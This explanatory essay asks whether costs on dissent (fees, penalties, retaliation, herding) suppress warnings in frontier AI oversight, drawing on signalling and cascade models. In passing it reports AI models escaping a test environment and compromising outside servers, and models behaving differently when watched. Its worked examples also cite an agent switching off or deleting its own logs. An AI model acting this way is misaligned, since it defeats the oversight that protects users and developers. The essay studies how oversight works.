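# Does Raising the Cost of Dissent Suppress the Warnings AI Oversight Most Needs?

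## What does it mean to put a price on dissent?

Before a company releases a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems, people try to judge whether it could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into other companies' computers, or escaping its developer's control. They do not always agree. A member of a safety team may think a model is more dangerous than her colleagues do, or an outside tester may reject the reasoning a company used to clear its own product. A person who speaks up may lose time, money, standing or a job. Institutions impose some of these costs on purpose, to keep weak objections out of a crowded process, while others are unplanned. All of them affect which warnings reach the people in charge, and the dispute is about whether the warnings they suppress are ones that oversight can do without.

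### Who judges an AI system

Most of the judging happens inside the companies. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes how internal teams first assess what a model can do in dangerous areas, then whether the safeguards are good enough. These teams advise, but they don't make the final decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts draft a report on the risks of its Claude models every three to six months, colleagues check it for flaws, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives a similar role to a Safety Advisory Group. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them (the group cannot "filibuster"), though the board may reverse the decision. These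 arrangements also change. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, OpenAI broke up that team in the summer of 2026 and put different senior staff in charge of biology and cybersecurity, so no single team now oversees all the risks.

Outside evaluators are organisations that test or audit a company's models without being part of the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among a small number of specialised private ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* sorts their work into three forms: independent tests in areas such as biosecurity, reviews of the company's own methods, and trials in which experts use the model on tasks from their field. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators have mostly tested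 models through an external interface, and so learn little about how a company uses and guards its models internally.

That has begun to change. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, spent six days at OpenAI after internal models had escaped a test environment and compromised the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI software. The investigators could not query the model involved. The law has started to call for outsiders too. Charnock and colleagues cite an EU code of practice that commits its signatories to using independent evaluators, and an Illinois statute that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. But in most cases companies still decide whether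 to grant access, so evaluators, as *Frontier AI Auditing* puts it, "depend on company goodwill".

Government institutes are in much the same position. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits the American and British institutes with "concrete improvements" to its systems. Yet the UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) treats the reversal as a softening of the American stance. Nothing suggests that Washington was punishing the institute for a finding, but the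 episode shows that others can take away an evaluator's access.

Companies sometimes put the same question to a panel of graders, who may be people or AI models that mark another model's output. Anthropic used a panel of 16 staff to judge its model Claude Opus 4.6, because the model had already reached the ceiling on most of the automated tests of autonomy. The most important question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five of the 16 at first chose something other than the most reassuring answer. Anthropic followed up with those five in direct messages and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never said that the model fell short of it.

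In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR said it had no reason to think the messages put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. But it warned that people may feel more pressure to give a comforting answer in a conversation than in a survey.

### Dissent, and five ways to charge for it

Dissent is a judgment that differs from the view of the majority or of management and is stated to those who decide. Private doubts and complaints to a friend are not dissent. The five survey answers and METR's review were both mild dissent. METR agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but held that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. A person can also dissent by saying the majority is too alarmed. Warnings are the harder problem, because a lost warning can leave a danger in place.

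The price of dissent is everything a person expects to lose or suffer by dissenting: fees, lost pay, reputation, access, effort or retaliation. The expectation matters because an engineer who fears for her job will keep quiet even if her manager would never have fired her. For the five people on Anthropic's panel, the price was probably tiny, a message from a colleague and the bother of explaining themselves, but their 11 reassuring colleagues did not face it.

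Costs come in five kinds:

- A fee or deposit. Between 2013 and 2017, for example, British workers had to pay to take an employer to an employment tribunal.
- A penalty for disagreeing with the majority. A grader earns a bonus only when her mark matches the one most other graders gave.
- Loss of reputation. A researcher warns of a danger, nothing happens, and colleagues take the next warning less seriously.
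- A heavy burden of proof. A release committee will hear an objection only if the objector brings a working demonstration of the harm.
- Retaliation, which is a cost imposed on a dissenter by someone whom the dissent threatens. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 allege something of this kind, and the company denies it, in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

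Who ends up paying matters a great deal. A fee is a flat cost that every dissenter pays, right or wrong. A refundable deposit is an error-contingent cost, because every dissenter must put up the money but only those who turn out to be mistaken lose it. The penalty for disagreeing with the majority fits neither description very well. It falls on whoever is outnumbered, so a grader who notices something everyone else missed pays the same penalty as one who was careless.

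Reputational harm is harder to pin down. *Anonymous Accountability* (2026) models experts who benefit from being thought able and therefore choose their reports with their image in mind. When the audience waits for the facts before judging an expert, only mistaken warnings hurt her reputation, but a correct warning hurts it just as much when the audience judges her immediately by how far she differs from everyone else. Evaluators can also lose standing for reasons other than their findings. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with money and careers.

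The burden of proof can fall on the developer or on the doubter. Anthropic recommends that every developer in the industry "should make a strong argument" that its system will not make catastrophe significantly more likely, although it says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. Under that rule, a doubter only needs to find a flaw in the argument. The forum essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* contends that evaluations have in practice moved the burden off the companies. This criticism is strong wherever a model is considered acceptable until a tester proves otherwise, because the tester then needs time and access that the company controls.

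Besides dismissing a critic, a company can retaliate by suspending a researcher's account or threatening to sue. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes proposals for "safe-harbour" agreements that would protect good-faith evaluators from both. An evaluator may also have to consider powers that a company never uses. While METR was writing its review, Anthropic held a general right to veto publication. Anthropic neither used the veto nor redacted anything, but METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. An evaluator who signs an agreement that includes a veto knows that the company could block publication of weeks of work.

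### Misses, false alarms and base rates

An overseer, whether a chief executive, a board or a regulator, can make two kinds of error: a miss, which is a real danger that no one acts on, and a false alarm, which is a warning about a danger that doesn't exist. The number of each depends on how good the reviewers are and on the base rate, which is the share of systems that are dangerous.

In an invented example, reviewers examine 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous. They warn about 80 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones, and the overseer acts on every warning.

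| | Dangerous models | Safe models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone warns | 16 | 98 (false alarms) | 114 |
| No one warns | 4 (misses) | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

These are decent reviewers, but only 16 of their 114 warnings are correct, about one in seven, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. If 200 of the thousand models were dangerous, the same reviewers would issue 160 correct warnings and 80 false ones, and would look like much better judges. A poor record of warnings can therefore result from danger being rare, and isn't enough to show that the reviewers are careless.

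False alarms delay useful products and take up the time of the few people able to check them. METR's review of one section of a risk report ran from early March to late April 2026. Charnock and colleagues list slowed or displaced work among the drawbacks of closer assessment. An overseer who has sat through 98 false alarms may also no longer be reading carefully when the next good warning arrives.

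Missing a problem allows the harm to happen, or at least gives it time to grow. The Next Web reports that the breakout at OpenAI went on for months before anyone caught it.

Reviewers' silence is only one reason that oversight misses problems. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes how some models behave differently when they know someone is watching, so the reviewer sees nothing to warn about. In an early account of its work, the UK AI Security Institute called the science "too nascent" for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

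A reviewer can also give a warning that nobody follows up. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* covers 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Its researchers classed 179 findings as significant risks, and for 154 of them (86 percent) they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. Companies may have fixed some of those problems quietly, so the share that went unaddressed could be lower. The figure still suggests that making dissent easier would achieve little where nobody has to answer it.

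### Two rival claims

Defenders of a cost argue that the overseer's attention is scarce. If objecting is free, people will object out of habit, to draw notice, or because they dislike the company, and the overseer cannot easily tell them apart from someone who has found a problem. A cost deters people with weak grounds for objecting, and those who still object show that they believe what they say, which gives the overseer a reason to listen. On this view, the cost also helps serious dissenters, who compete with fewer careless ones for attention. In the example, a well-chosen cost might remove 80 of the 98 false alarms and none of the 16 correct warnings, leaving 34 warnings, nearly half of them right.

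The opposing claim is that a price on dissent discourages people from giving warnings while they are still early enough to be useful. Suppose someone has seen a model do something odd twice in several thousand runs and thinks there is perhaps a 30 percent chance that it means anything. She knows she will probably turn out to be wrong, so a cost imposed on dissenters who are wrong weighs most on people in her position. Yet any overseer would want to hear about a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe, and if she waits for proof, the model may already be in use.

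Anthropic's survey had a small version of this problem. The lowest option on its main question was "<50% chance", so an employee who put the danger at 30 percent would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at zero. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any figure.

Raising the cost of dissent may also change who keeps dissenting. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models people who want to express dissent but also want to avoid punishment by an authority. In one version of the model, where the authority sees everything and punishes in proportion, the outcome depends entirely on how bold people are relative to how severe the punishment is. But boldness, savings and a second job offer can all make the cost easier to bear without making a person's warnings more accurate. The first claim requires that people with good warnings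 find the cost easier to bear than people with bad ones do, and the second denies that this is reliably so.

An overseer can't easily tell whether putting a cost on dissent removes only false alarms or correct warnings too. Suppose it removes 80 false alarms but also 8 of the 16 correct warnings, the early ones. The overseer now receives 26 warnings, of which 8 are right. That is almost one in three, up from one in seven, so it looks like progress. But misses have risen from 4 to 12. Avoiding 80 false alarms is worth 8 more misses only if a miss is less than ten times as bad as a false alarm. That is hard to believe when a false alarm means a delayed release and a miss means a catastrophe.

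So a rise in the share of warnings that prove correct cannot settle the matter, although the first claim predicts it and it is the easiest thing to measure. The useful evidence is how many real dangers people report before and after the cost of dissent changes, while the dangers stay about as common. It would also help to know who stopped giving warnings, and whether the remaining correct warnings come later than before. All of this requires learning the truth without relying on the warnings, either from an outcome that everyone eventually sees or from a test in which the organisers planted the fault.

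AI oversight offers little of this kind of evidence so far. The Belfer Center's researchers counted 1,120 published findings, but no one has a matching count of the findings that evaluators or staff kept to themselves. Successful warnings are also hard to verify, because a company that heeds one may prevent the accident that would have proved the dissenter right. Courts and drug regulators have longer records, and in some of them the cost of dissent changed on a known date.

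## When does a cost separate good warnings from bad ones?

A cost on dissent works as its defenders intend only if people with good grounds for objecting can bear it more easily than people with weak grounds. Economists worked out this condition while studying hiring. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, and every applicant would like to seem able. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked when an employer could learn anything from a qualification such as a degree. His answer relies on costly signals, acts that are informative because they are easier for people who have the quality they indicate.

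### Why the cost has to differ between people

In Spence's example, workers in one group are each worth 1 to an employer, and workers in the other are each worth 2. Schooling doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit costs a less able worker 1 and an able worker 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. An able worker who spends 0.75 on schooling ends up with 1.25, more than the 1 she would get without it. A less able worker would have to spend 1.5 and would end up with 0.5, so she goes without schooling and takes the 1. The employer can now tell the two groups apart, and any requirement between 1 and 2 units would do the same.

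If schooling costs everyone 1 per unit, everybody meets a requirement below 1 unit and nobody meets a higher one, so the employer learns nothing either way.

Raising a requirement that already works doesn't help either. In Spence's model, requiring 1.9 units of education sorts workers exactly as well as requiring 1.1, but leaves the able ones worse off. Spence also noted that an employer may be wrong about the people a requirement drives away and never find out, because the employer never sees them. An overseer who assumes that quiet staff have nothing to report may be wrong and never find out for the same reason.

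A cost can also track one quality and miss another, so it may sort people by their savings and not by their judgment.

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) reports an experiment on signal costs and honesty with 196 students in Budapest. Each sender had a hidden "quality", high or low, and sent one of two signals to a partner, who then decided whether to hand over a prize. All the senders wanted the prize, but the partner did well only by giving it to high-quality senders and refusing the rest. When both signals cost the same, 49 percent of signals were honest, about what guessing would produce. Adding the same extra cost to the stronger signal for everyone raised honesty to 56 percent. When the extra cost was 1,500 forints for low-quality senders and 200 for high-quality ones, honesty reached 71 percent. The amount that high-quality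 senders paid made no significant difference to honesty.

The theory did fairly well, though the partners still chose correctly only 58 percent of the time under the best arrangement. In the last rounds, about a third of the high-quality senders weren't using the strong signal, even though it would have benefited them. If the signal were a warning, many warnings would be lost even under conditions designed to favour them.

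*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that a signal can be honest without hurting its sender. Biologists had long argued over this, with the peacock's train as the usual example. Honest senders can lose nothing, or even gain, by signalling, provided that anyone who cheated would lose more than they gained. For warnings, this favours a penalty that people expect to face only if they are wrong.

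### When talk is enough

Often a listener can tell good warnings from bad ones without any cost to the sender. Economists call messages that cost nothing to send cheap talk, and *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when they are believable. In one example, a company has a demanding job and an easy one, and doesn't know whether an applicant, Sally, has high or low ability. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the company believes her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the company learns nothing from her claim that her ability is high.

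Most real cases fall between these two. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that messages that are free to send can still carry information when interests differ, but only coarse information, and that it improves as interests converge. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the original proof, and the theorem stands.

For example, suppose a danger is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the overseer wants the response to match it. The reviewer wants a response 0.1 stronger than the overseer would choose. If the reviewer reports exact figures, she will exaggerate them and the overseer will discount them, until the figures carry no information. But she can credibly use two words, "minor" for dangers below 0.3 and "serious" for those above. The overseer then responds at the average level for each word, 0.15 or 0.65. At a danger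 of exactly 0.3, the reviewer wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between those two responses, so she prefers to say "minor" when the danger is lower and "serious" when it is higher. If she wanted a response at least 0.25 stronger than the overseer would choose, she could not credibly use even two words.

Farrell and Rabin also describe a trap in which a listener who expects noise can reasonably ignore everything, and a speaker who expects to be ignored has no reason to choose her words carefully. They doubt this happens often among people who share a language and interests, because listeners usually start from what the words mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

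A safety reviewer who wants to prevent a catastrophe as much as the overseer does can say what she thinks, and a cost on speaking would only get in her way. Such a cost becomes useful when their interests diverge. Even then, the institution could penalize false statements and leave speech itself free. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyses the case where a speaker can misreport at a cost, and how much she reveals depends on the size of that cost.

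### One reviewer's decision

Unlike Sally, who knows her own ability, a reviewer of AI models usually has to guess whether something odd she has seen matters. Suppose she thinks the model is dangerous with probability p. If she warns and events prove her right, she gains B = 10 in credit and in the satisfaction of having prevented harm. If she warns and is wrong, she loses L = 2 in reputation. Warning also has a flat cost c, whether she is right or wrong. If she says nothing, she gains and loses nothing.

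Her expected gain from warning is p × B − (1 − p) × L − c. That is zero or more when

p ≥ (L + c) / (B + L).

The figure on the right is her speaking threshold, the lowest probability of danger at which she finds it worthwhile to warn. With no charge, the threshold is 2/12, or 17 percent. A charge of 3 raises it to 42 percent and a charge of 6 to 67 percent.

Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 5 percent chance that the model is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 19. She then sees incidents, such as an agent switching off its own logging. Each incident is three times as likely in a dangerous model as in a safe one, so each one triples the odds.

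| Incidents so far | Her probability of danger | No charge | Charge of 3 | Charge of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | silent | silent | silent |
| 1 | 14% | silent | silent | silent |
| 2 | 32% | warns | silent | silent |
| 3 | 59% | warns | warns | silent |
| 4 | 81% | warns | warns | warns |

Each increase in the flat cost delays the warning by one incident. The numbers are invented, and others would produce longer or shorter delays, but in this model a higher flat cost never makes anyone speak sooner.

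The overseer also has a threshold. Suppose that looking into a possible danger always finds it if it exists, and that missing a danger is 50 times as bad for her as having to look. Then she should look whenever the probability of danger is at least 2 percent, so she would have wanted to look before the first incident. Even with no charge, the reviewer waits far too long for her, and any charge widens the gap. A threshold of 67 percent would suit her only if having to look were about two-thirds as bad as missing a danger. That could be true if looking meant withdrawing a product that millions of people use, or if so many warnings arrived that each one crowded out something important. It is much less plausible if looking means spending an afternoon reading logs.

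A charge does make the warnings that get through more reliable. Under a charge of 6, the reviewer warns the overseer only when the probability is at least 81 percent. But the overseer also has to interpret silence. With no charge, silence means that the probability is at most 14 percent, while under the highest charge the probability may be 59 percent. An overseer who takes silence as reassurance is worse off than she was with no charge, even though the warnings she receives are more reliable.

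The model also exposes a difference between hiring and warning. In Spence's example the able workers know that they are able. A reviewer who is 32 percent sure doesn't know whether she belongs among those who are right, so a cost can sort people only by how confident they are. Confidence and accuracy can come apart. Take a colleague who overreacts and treats each incident as multiplying the odds by nine. She reaches 81 percent after two incidents and warns even under a charge of 6, while the careful reviewer, who has seen the same two incidents, stays quiet until there have been four. Among reviewers like these, the high charge filters out the careful one. (People may also keep quiet because they defer to what colleagues have already concluded, and that requires no charge at all.)

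### Charging only for mistakes

Suppose the reviewer pays c only if she turns out to be wrong, as with a refundable deposit. Her threshold becomes (L + c) / (B + L + c). With a charge of 3, the threshold is 33 percent, compared with 42 percent under a flat cost. With a charge of 6, it is 44 percent, compared with 67 percent.

The improvement is a bit uneven. With a charge of 6, she now warns after the third incident instead of the fourth. With a charge of 3, she still waits for the third, because two incidents take her only to 32 percent, just below her threshold. An institution could also cancel the benefit by setting a larger penalty. A charge of 18 that falls only on mistakes returns her threshold to 67 percent. The more lasting advantage is that a reviewer who was right doesn't bear the charge, which may affect whether she can warn again.

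All this assumes that someone eventually finds out who was right, which is doubtful when a company heeds the warning. If half of all correct warnings are counted as mistakes, every threshold doubles. With no charge, the reviewer waits until she is 33 percent sure. A flat charge of 3 raises that to 83 percent, and a flat charge of 6 raises it to 133 percent, which means she never warns. If she is charged only when the institution judges her wrong, the thresholds are 67 percent for a charge of 3 and 89 percent for a charge of 6. That is still better than a flat charge, but either charge can now keep her quiet when danger is more likely than not.

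Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, gives hospital whistleblowers almost the same payoffs, except that their reward depends on whether management upholds the report. This is probably closer to how most workplaces operate. The fairness of a deposit then depends on the person who decides whether to return it, who may be the manager whose project the warning threatens.

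### When the cost grows with the danger

Retaliation follows a different pattern because people retaliate when they feel threatened, and a more serious warning usually threatens them more. If we ignore doubt about whether the danger is real and let S be its severity, the reviewer gains 10 × S from speaking, since a more severe danger means more harm to prevent. She loses 2 × S² from retaliation.

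At S = 1 she gains 10 and loses 2, so she speaks. Her net gain peaks at 12.5 when S = 2.5. At S = 5 she would gain and lose 50, and at S = 8 she would gain 80 and lose 128. She therefore reports only dangers with S below 5 and stays silent about the gravest ones. If she instead lost a flat 6 for any warning, she would withhold only warnings about dangers with S below 0.6, which an overseer might be glad not to receive.

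The result depends on retaliation growing faster than the reward. If the retaliation she faced were 2 × S instead, she would speak up about everything. There is reason to expect retaliation to grow faster in at least some organisations. A report of a minor bug embarrasses one engineer, but a finding that stops a launch threatens everyone who promised it to investors. Ercole adds that testifying exposes a witness's own conduct to scrutiny, and that this burden is heavier when the problem extends throughout the organisation.

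The reviewer can also protect herself by understating the danger. If both her reward and the retaliation depend on how severe she says the danger is, she does best by rating every serious danger 2.5. The overseer then receives a warning but treats it as moderate.

### Who goes quiet in a population

In the model from *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, people also soften what they say. Each person has a level of dissent she would like to express, from 0 to 1, and a degree of boldness, which is how much she values expressing that dissent compared with avoiding punishment. An authority tolerates dissent up to some level and punishes whatever it notices above that level, and stronger dissent is easier to notice.

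The authority can punish in two ways. Under uniform punishment, everyone it catches gets the same penalty, as when a government cuts off any reporter it considers hostile. Under proportional punishment, the penalty grows with how far someone exceeds the tolerated level, like a speeding fine.

The table shows one case with invented values. The authority tolerates dissent up to 0.2 and has at least a 50% chance of noticing any dissent above that limit. Everyone is equally bold. The proportional penalty is 2 per unit of dissent above the limit, and the uniform penalty is 1.

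| Dissent she would like to express | What she expresses under uniform punishment | What she expresses under proportional punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Under uniform punishment, the strongest dissenters speak freely. Anyone who exceeds what the authority tolerates faces the same penalty, so she may as well say everything she wants to, and only people who want to say a lot find the penalty worth it. The person at 0.4 retreats to what the authority tolerates. Under proportional punishment with imperfect surveillance, people with intermediate views speak freely, because a small infraction is less likely to be noticed and brings only a small penalty if it is. The person at 0.9 still speaks but softens her dissent to 0.6, and an overseer could misread that weaker warning.

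An authority can always silence everyone by tolerating nothing, watching everything and threatening a harsh enough penalty. If people believe the threat, the authority never has to punish anybody. In simulations with 100,000 people, an authority that adjusted its policy gradually often ended up close to this one, and it introduced severe penalties only once most people had already given in. Where the population was bold enough from the start, the authority usually ended up tolerating nearly all dissent. So the fact that a company has never punished a dissenter is, by itself, weak evidence that it tolerates dissent, because its staff might have learned long ago not to try.

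However, the model describes authorities and whole populations, which differ from expert panels in important ways. The model's authority wants as little dissent as possible, whereas at least some boards and safety officers want to hear bad news. The model also leaves out whether anyone is right or wrong, since a level of 0.9 measures how much someone wants to object, regardless of her evidence. The narrower lesson for a panel of reviewers is that two penalties that look similarly strict on paper can silence quite different people.

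### The best case for a cost

Defenders of a charge for objecting can reply that the reviewer in the threshold model gains from speaking only if she is right, while real objectors sometimes enjoy the attention or want to hurt a rival. Suppose such a person gains 4 from objecting, whether or not there is any danger. With no charge, she objects even when she thinks the probability of danger is zero. A flat charge of 4 raises her threshold to 17 percent, which was the sincere reviewer's threshold before any charge.

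The same cost applies to the sincere reviewer and raises her threshold to 50 percent. If the institution penalizes only mistakes, it needs a penalty of 4.8 to hold the attention-seeker to 17 percent, which raises the sincere reviewer's threshold to about 40 percent. That is less damaging, but with the incidents in the earlier table, she would wait for the third one under either rule. Whether deterring attention-seekers justifies this delay depends on how many there are and how long it takes to deal with each one. A cost makes more sense for a public inbox than for a panel of 16 people whom the company picked for their expertise.

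Banking has a similar problem. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities and face fines if they fail to report money laundering. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, shows that excessive fines lead banks to report so much that the reports become less informative overall. Lower fines and a fee for each report would counteract this. This is a good argument for charging for reports, but it depends on a penalty for silence that pushes banks to report transactions they don't really suspect. Most people who review AI models have more to fear from speaking than from keeping quiet, so a fee would push them further toward silence.

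The worry isn't always borne out in banking either. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, studied how Italian banks' reporting changed after on-site inspections. The banks filed more reports, and the increase was not confined to low-quality ones. In this case, at least, pressure to report led banks to provide useful information that had been missing from their reporting.

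Requiring evidence is a more promising way to separate good warnings from bad ones, because it can satisfy Spence's condition that the requirement be easier to meet for people with good grounds. Someone who has seen an agent delete its logs can attach the record in a few minutes, while someone with a vague dislike of the model would have to search for weeks or make something up. The evidence also gives the overseer something she can check.

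A cost stops separating good warnings from bad ones when the institution asks for too much. Spence points out that if schooling comes only in large increments, it may fail as a signal even when it costs able workers less. If workers in the original example could choose only 1 unit or 3, one unit would not distinguish the able workers, and three would cost them more than they gained. An institution that offers a choice between an offhand remark and a full working demonstration of harm has the same problem. A reviewer who has seen two strange runs out of several thousand can offer much more than a remark, but she can't yet produce the demonstration.

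A clever argument for a cost usually comes up as an objection to paying safety evaluators in cash instead of equity. Staff at AI companies receive much of their pay as equity (shares or rights to shares), which may lose value if the company delays a model. An evaluator who holds equity and objects anyway is acting against her own financial interest. The argument is that this makes her objection a stronger signal than the same words from someone with nothing to lose. Her colleagues may also find it easier to accept bad news from someone who shares their stake in the company.

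Suppose a warning delays the release and costs her 6 in share value. If she loses that much whether or not the danger is real, the cost is flat and her threshold is 67 percent. Her objection is then a stronger signal than that of a colleague paid in cash, who speaks at 17 percent, but only because she stayed quiet at 32 and 59 percent, when the colleague would already have spoken.

The argument is stronger if a disaster would also hurt the shares. A correct warning would then save her money she would have lost by staying silent, so her equity would penalize correct warnings less than mistaken ones. If the disaster would cost her 6, the same as the delay, her threshold falls to 44 percent, the same as if only mistaken warnings cost her money. For the threshold to return to 17 percent, the disaster would have to cost her 36, six times as much as the delay. That might be true of a failure that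 would ruin the company within months. It is less likely when most of the harm falls on outsiders or comes after she has sold her shares.

The value of the signal also depends on what the company does with it. If management has committed in advance to act at a given level of risk, it needs the evaluator's honest estimate, and her financial sacrifice adds nothing. An evaluator who cares little about money would speak sooner than the model predicts, but her sacrifice would also be weaker evidence of what she believes.

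Equity may affect her judgment as well as her willingness to speak. If she wants the shares to rise, she has a reason to explain incidents away. If she treats each incident as doubling the odds of danger when it should triple them, her estimate doesn't pass 67 percent until the sixth. A colleague paid in cash who read the evidence correctly would have warned after the second.

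## Why do experts hide minority views when no one charges them?

A reviewer may keep a correct warning to herself even when she faces no fee or penalty for giving it. If several colleagues have already voted the other way, she may reasonably conclude that they know something she doesn't. Economists call this herding: following the earlier or expected judgments of others against one's own evidence. Because of herding, an institution could abolish every fee and penalty for dissent and still receive unanimous advice from a panel whose members privately disagree.

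### How honest votes go wrong in sequence

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51 percent chance that A is the better one. Each person then gets an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A happens to choose first.

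The first person goes to A. The second person can work out the first person's tip, which cancels out her own, so she relies on the 51 percent odds favoring A and goes there too. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision. All 100 go to A, although together they have overwhelming evidence for B. Banerjee calls this a herd externality because the second person's choice is sensible for her but hides her tip from everyone behind her.

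Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often such a sequence goes wrong. An informational cascade begins when people's best choice is to copy those before them, whatever their own evidence shows. Suppose nine reviewers vote in turn on whether a model is dangerous or safe. The two possibilities are equally likely at the start, and the reviewers consider both kinds of mistake equally bad. Each reviewer has private evidence that is right 70 percent of the time and can see the earlier votes but not the reasons for them.

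1. The first reviewer votes with her evidence.
2. The second does the same if her evidence agrees with the first vote. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and she flips a coin.
3. If the first two votes match, the third reviewer follows them whatever her own evidence, and so does everyone after her. If the first two split, the third is in the same position as the first, and the process starts again.

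The first two reviewers are both right 59.5 percent of the time, both wrong 19.5 percent, and split the other 21 percent. Counting all the restarts, the sequence settles on the wrong answer about 25 percent of the time, which is hardly better than the 30 percent error rate of one reviewer deciding alone. If the nine had voted independently, their majority would have been wrong only about 10 percent of the time. With 21 independent votes, that falls below 3 percent, but adding people to the open sequence makes almost no difference.

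If the first two reviewers have voted "safe" and the third has evidence of danger, she should put the probability of danger at 43 percent, allowing for the chance that the second vote was a coin flip. That is less than half, so she votes "safe". An overseer who treated the nine "safe" votes as independent opinions would put the chance of danger at about 1 in 2,000. The real chance is about 1 in 4, because only the first two votes carried any information.

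The yes-or-no ballot causes much of the problem here, because a reviewer who had to give a probability would have written 43 percent. The result also depends on the assumption that both mistakes are equally bad. Reviewers who thought a missed danger was much worse than a false alarm would vote "dangerous" at 43 percent, and the panel would be more prone to cascades of needless warnings.

Cascades are also fragile. If someone published a log that pointed to danger and was as reliable as any one reviewer's evidence, later reviewers who had privately seen signs of danger would raise their estimate of the probability of danger from 43 to 64 percent and change their votes. Learning from other people can work well when they pass on what they know. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes outcomes that range from efficient pooling of information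 to a complete halt in learning.

### Wanting to look able

So far we have assumed that people want only the right answer. Neill's *Cascade Effects* distinguishes informational cascades from reputational ones, in which people also care how their choices make them look. The classic account of reputational cascades is Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). In their model, managers don't know whether their own information is any good. Able managers tend to see the same thing, while the others see only noise, so a disagreement between two managers suggests that at least one of them isn't able.

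In an invented example, two experts each have a 50 percent chance of being able. Able experts all see the same evidence, which is right 70 percent of the time, while the others' evidence is no better than a coin toss. The audience expects honest reports and eventually learns the truth. The table shows the probability it then gives to the second expert being able.

| | She was right | She was wrong |
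|---|---|---|
| She agreed with the first expert | 64% | 53% |
| She disagreed with the first expert | 47% | 20% |

Being wrong alone badly damages the second expert's reputation, but being wrong along with the first expert doesn't hurt it at all. Even if she dissents and the facts prove her right, her standing falls from 50 to 47 percent, which leaves her looking worse than if they had both been wrong. If she cares only about her reputation, she will therefore copy the first expert whatever she has seen.

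This result depends heavily on the assumption that able experts all see the same thing. If they made their mistakes independently, the audience would rate the second expert at 58 percent when she was right and 38 percent when she was wrong, whatever the first expert had said. A safety panel may be closer to this independent case if one member reads the model's code while another tests its knowledge of biology. It is closer to the original assumption if everyone reads the same summary and the audience thinks any competent person would draw the same conclusion from it.

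An expert can go along with the prevailing view even when nobody has spoken before her. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) studied experts who report to an audience that already has a view. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 5 percent chance of danger, and an expert whose evidence is right 60 percent of the time sees a sign of it. Her estimate rises only to about 7 percent. If she reports danger, she will probably look wrong, so she is tempted to report what the audience expects. The audience learns to allow for this and believes only coarse messages, much as in Crawford and Sobel's model of advice between people with different interests.

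*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) applies similar reasoning to a whole committee. If outsiders believe that able people agree, a public split makes every member look worse. In the invented example, before the truth is known, the audience gives each expert a 60 percent chance of being able if the two agree and 33 percent if they disagree. Both therefore gain by arguing in private and then announcing a single view. An overseer who hears only that view can't tell whether a committee of nine was unanimous or split five to four.

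### When career worries make experts cautious

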